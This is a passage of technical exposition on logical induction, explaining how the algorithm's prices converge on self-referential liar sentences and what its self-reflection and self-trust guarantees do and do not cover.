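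χₙ ⇔ ℙₙ('χₙ') < 0.8.

*Logical Induction* proves that ℙₙ(χₙ) converges to 0.8. If the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, when χₙ is true, and collect 1 for each share. If it were above 0.81 infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling. Each χₙ has a definite truth value, which can be found by computing the price on day n, but the price comes so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can reliably tell in advance whether it will be above or below. The chance of being just under the threshold corresponds here to a frequency, in that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 for infinitely many n.

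A similar guarantee covers the algorithm's estimates of its own probabilities. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be an efficiently generated list of sentences, and let δₙ be a margin that shrinks to 0. If ℙₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b and is more than δₙ away from both, then ℙₙ gives the statement a < ℙₙ('φₙ') < b a probability that tends to 1. If ℙₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval by more than δₙ, that probability tends to 0. The theorem requires nothing within the margin, where liar sentences would cause problems. It also guarantees nothing about any particular sentence on any particular day, and the known bounds on how fast the errors shrink are poor.

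The condition on expectations also has an asymptotic counterpart. As n grows, the difference between the algorithm's day-n estimate of a quantity and its day-n estimate of that estimate tends to 0. The same holds for its day-n estimate of what it will estimate on a later day, so the algorithm does not expect its estimates to rise or fall on average.

A reasoner can agree with its future self on average without trusting it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives φ probability ½ and is certain that its future self will give φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected value for the future probability is ½, as required, but it expects its future self to be completely wrong. The expectation-reflective 𝔼 that gave a liar sentence probability 0.5 had a milder form of the same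 problem, since its expected value for E('G') was 0.2 when G was true and 0.8 when G was false.

Trust is the stronger requirement that if the reasoner learns it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least p. No sensible reasoner satisfies this for every sentence. For example, φ could be the liar sentence "my later probability for φ is below ½". On learning that the later probability will be above ½, the reasoner should conclude that φ is false. *Logical Induction* therefore proves a version that replaces the sharp cutoff at p with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the later probability increases just past p. The paper's algorithm satisfies this version in the limit, even for liar sentences.
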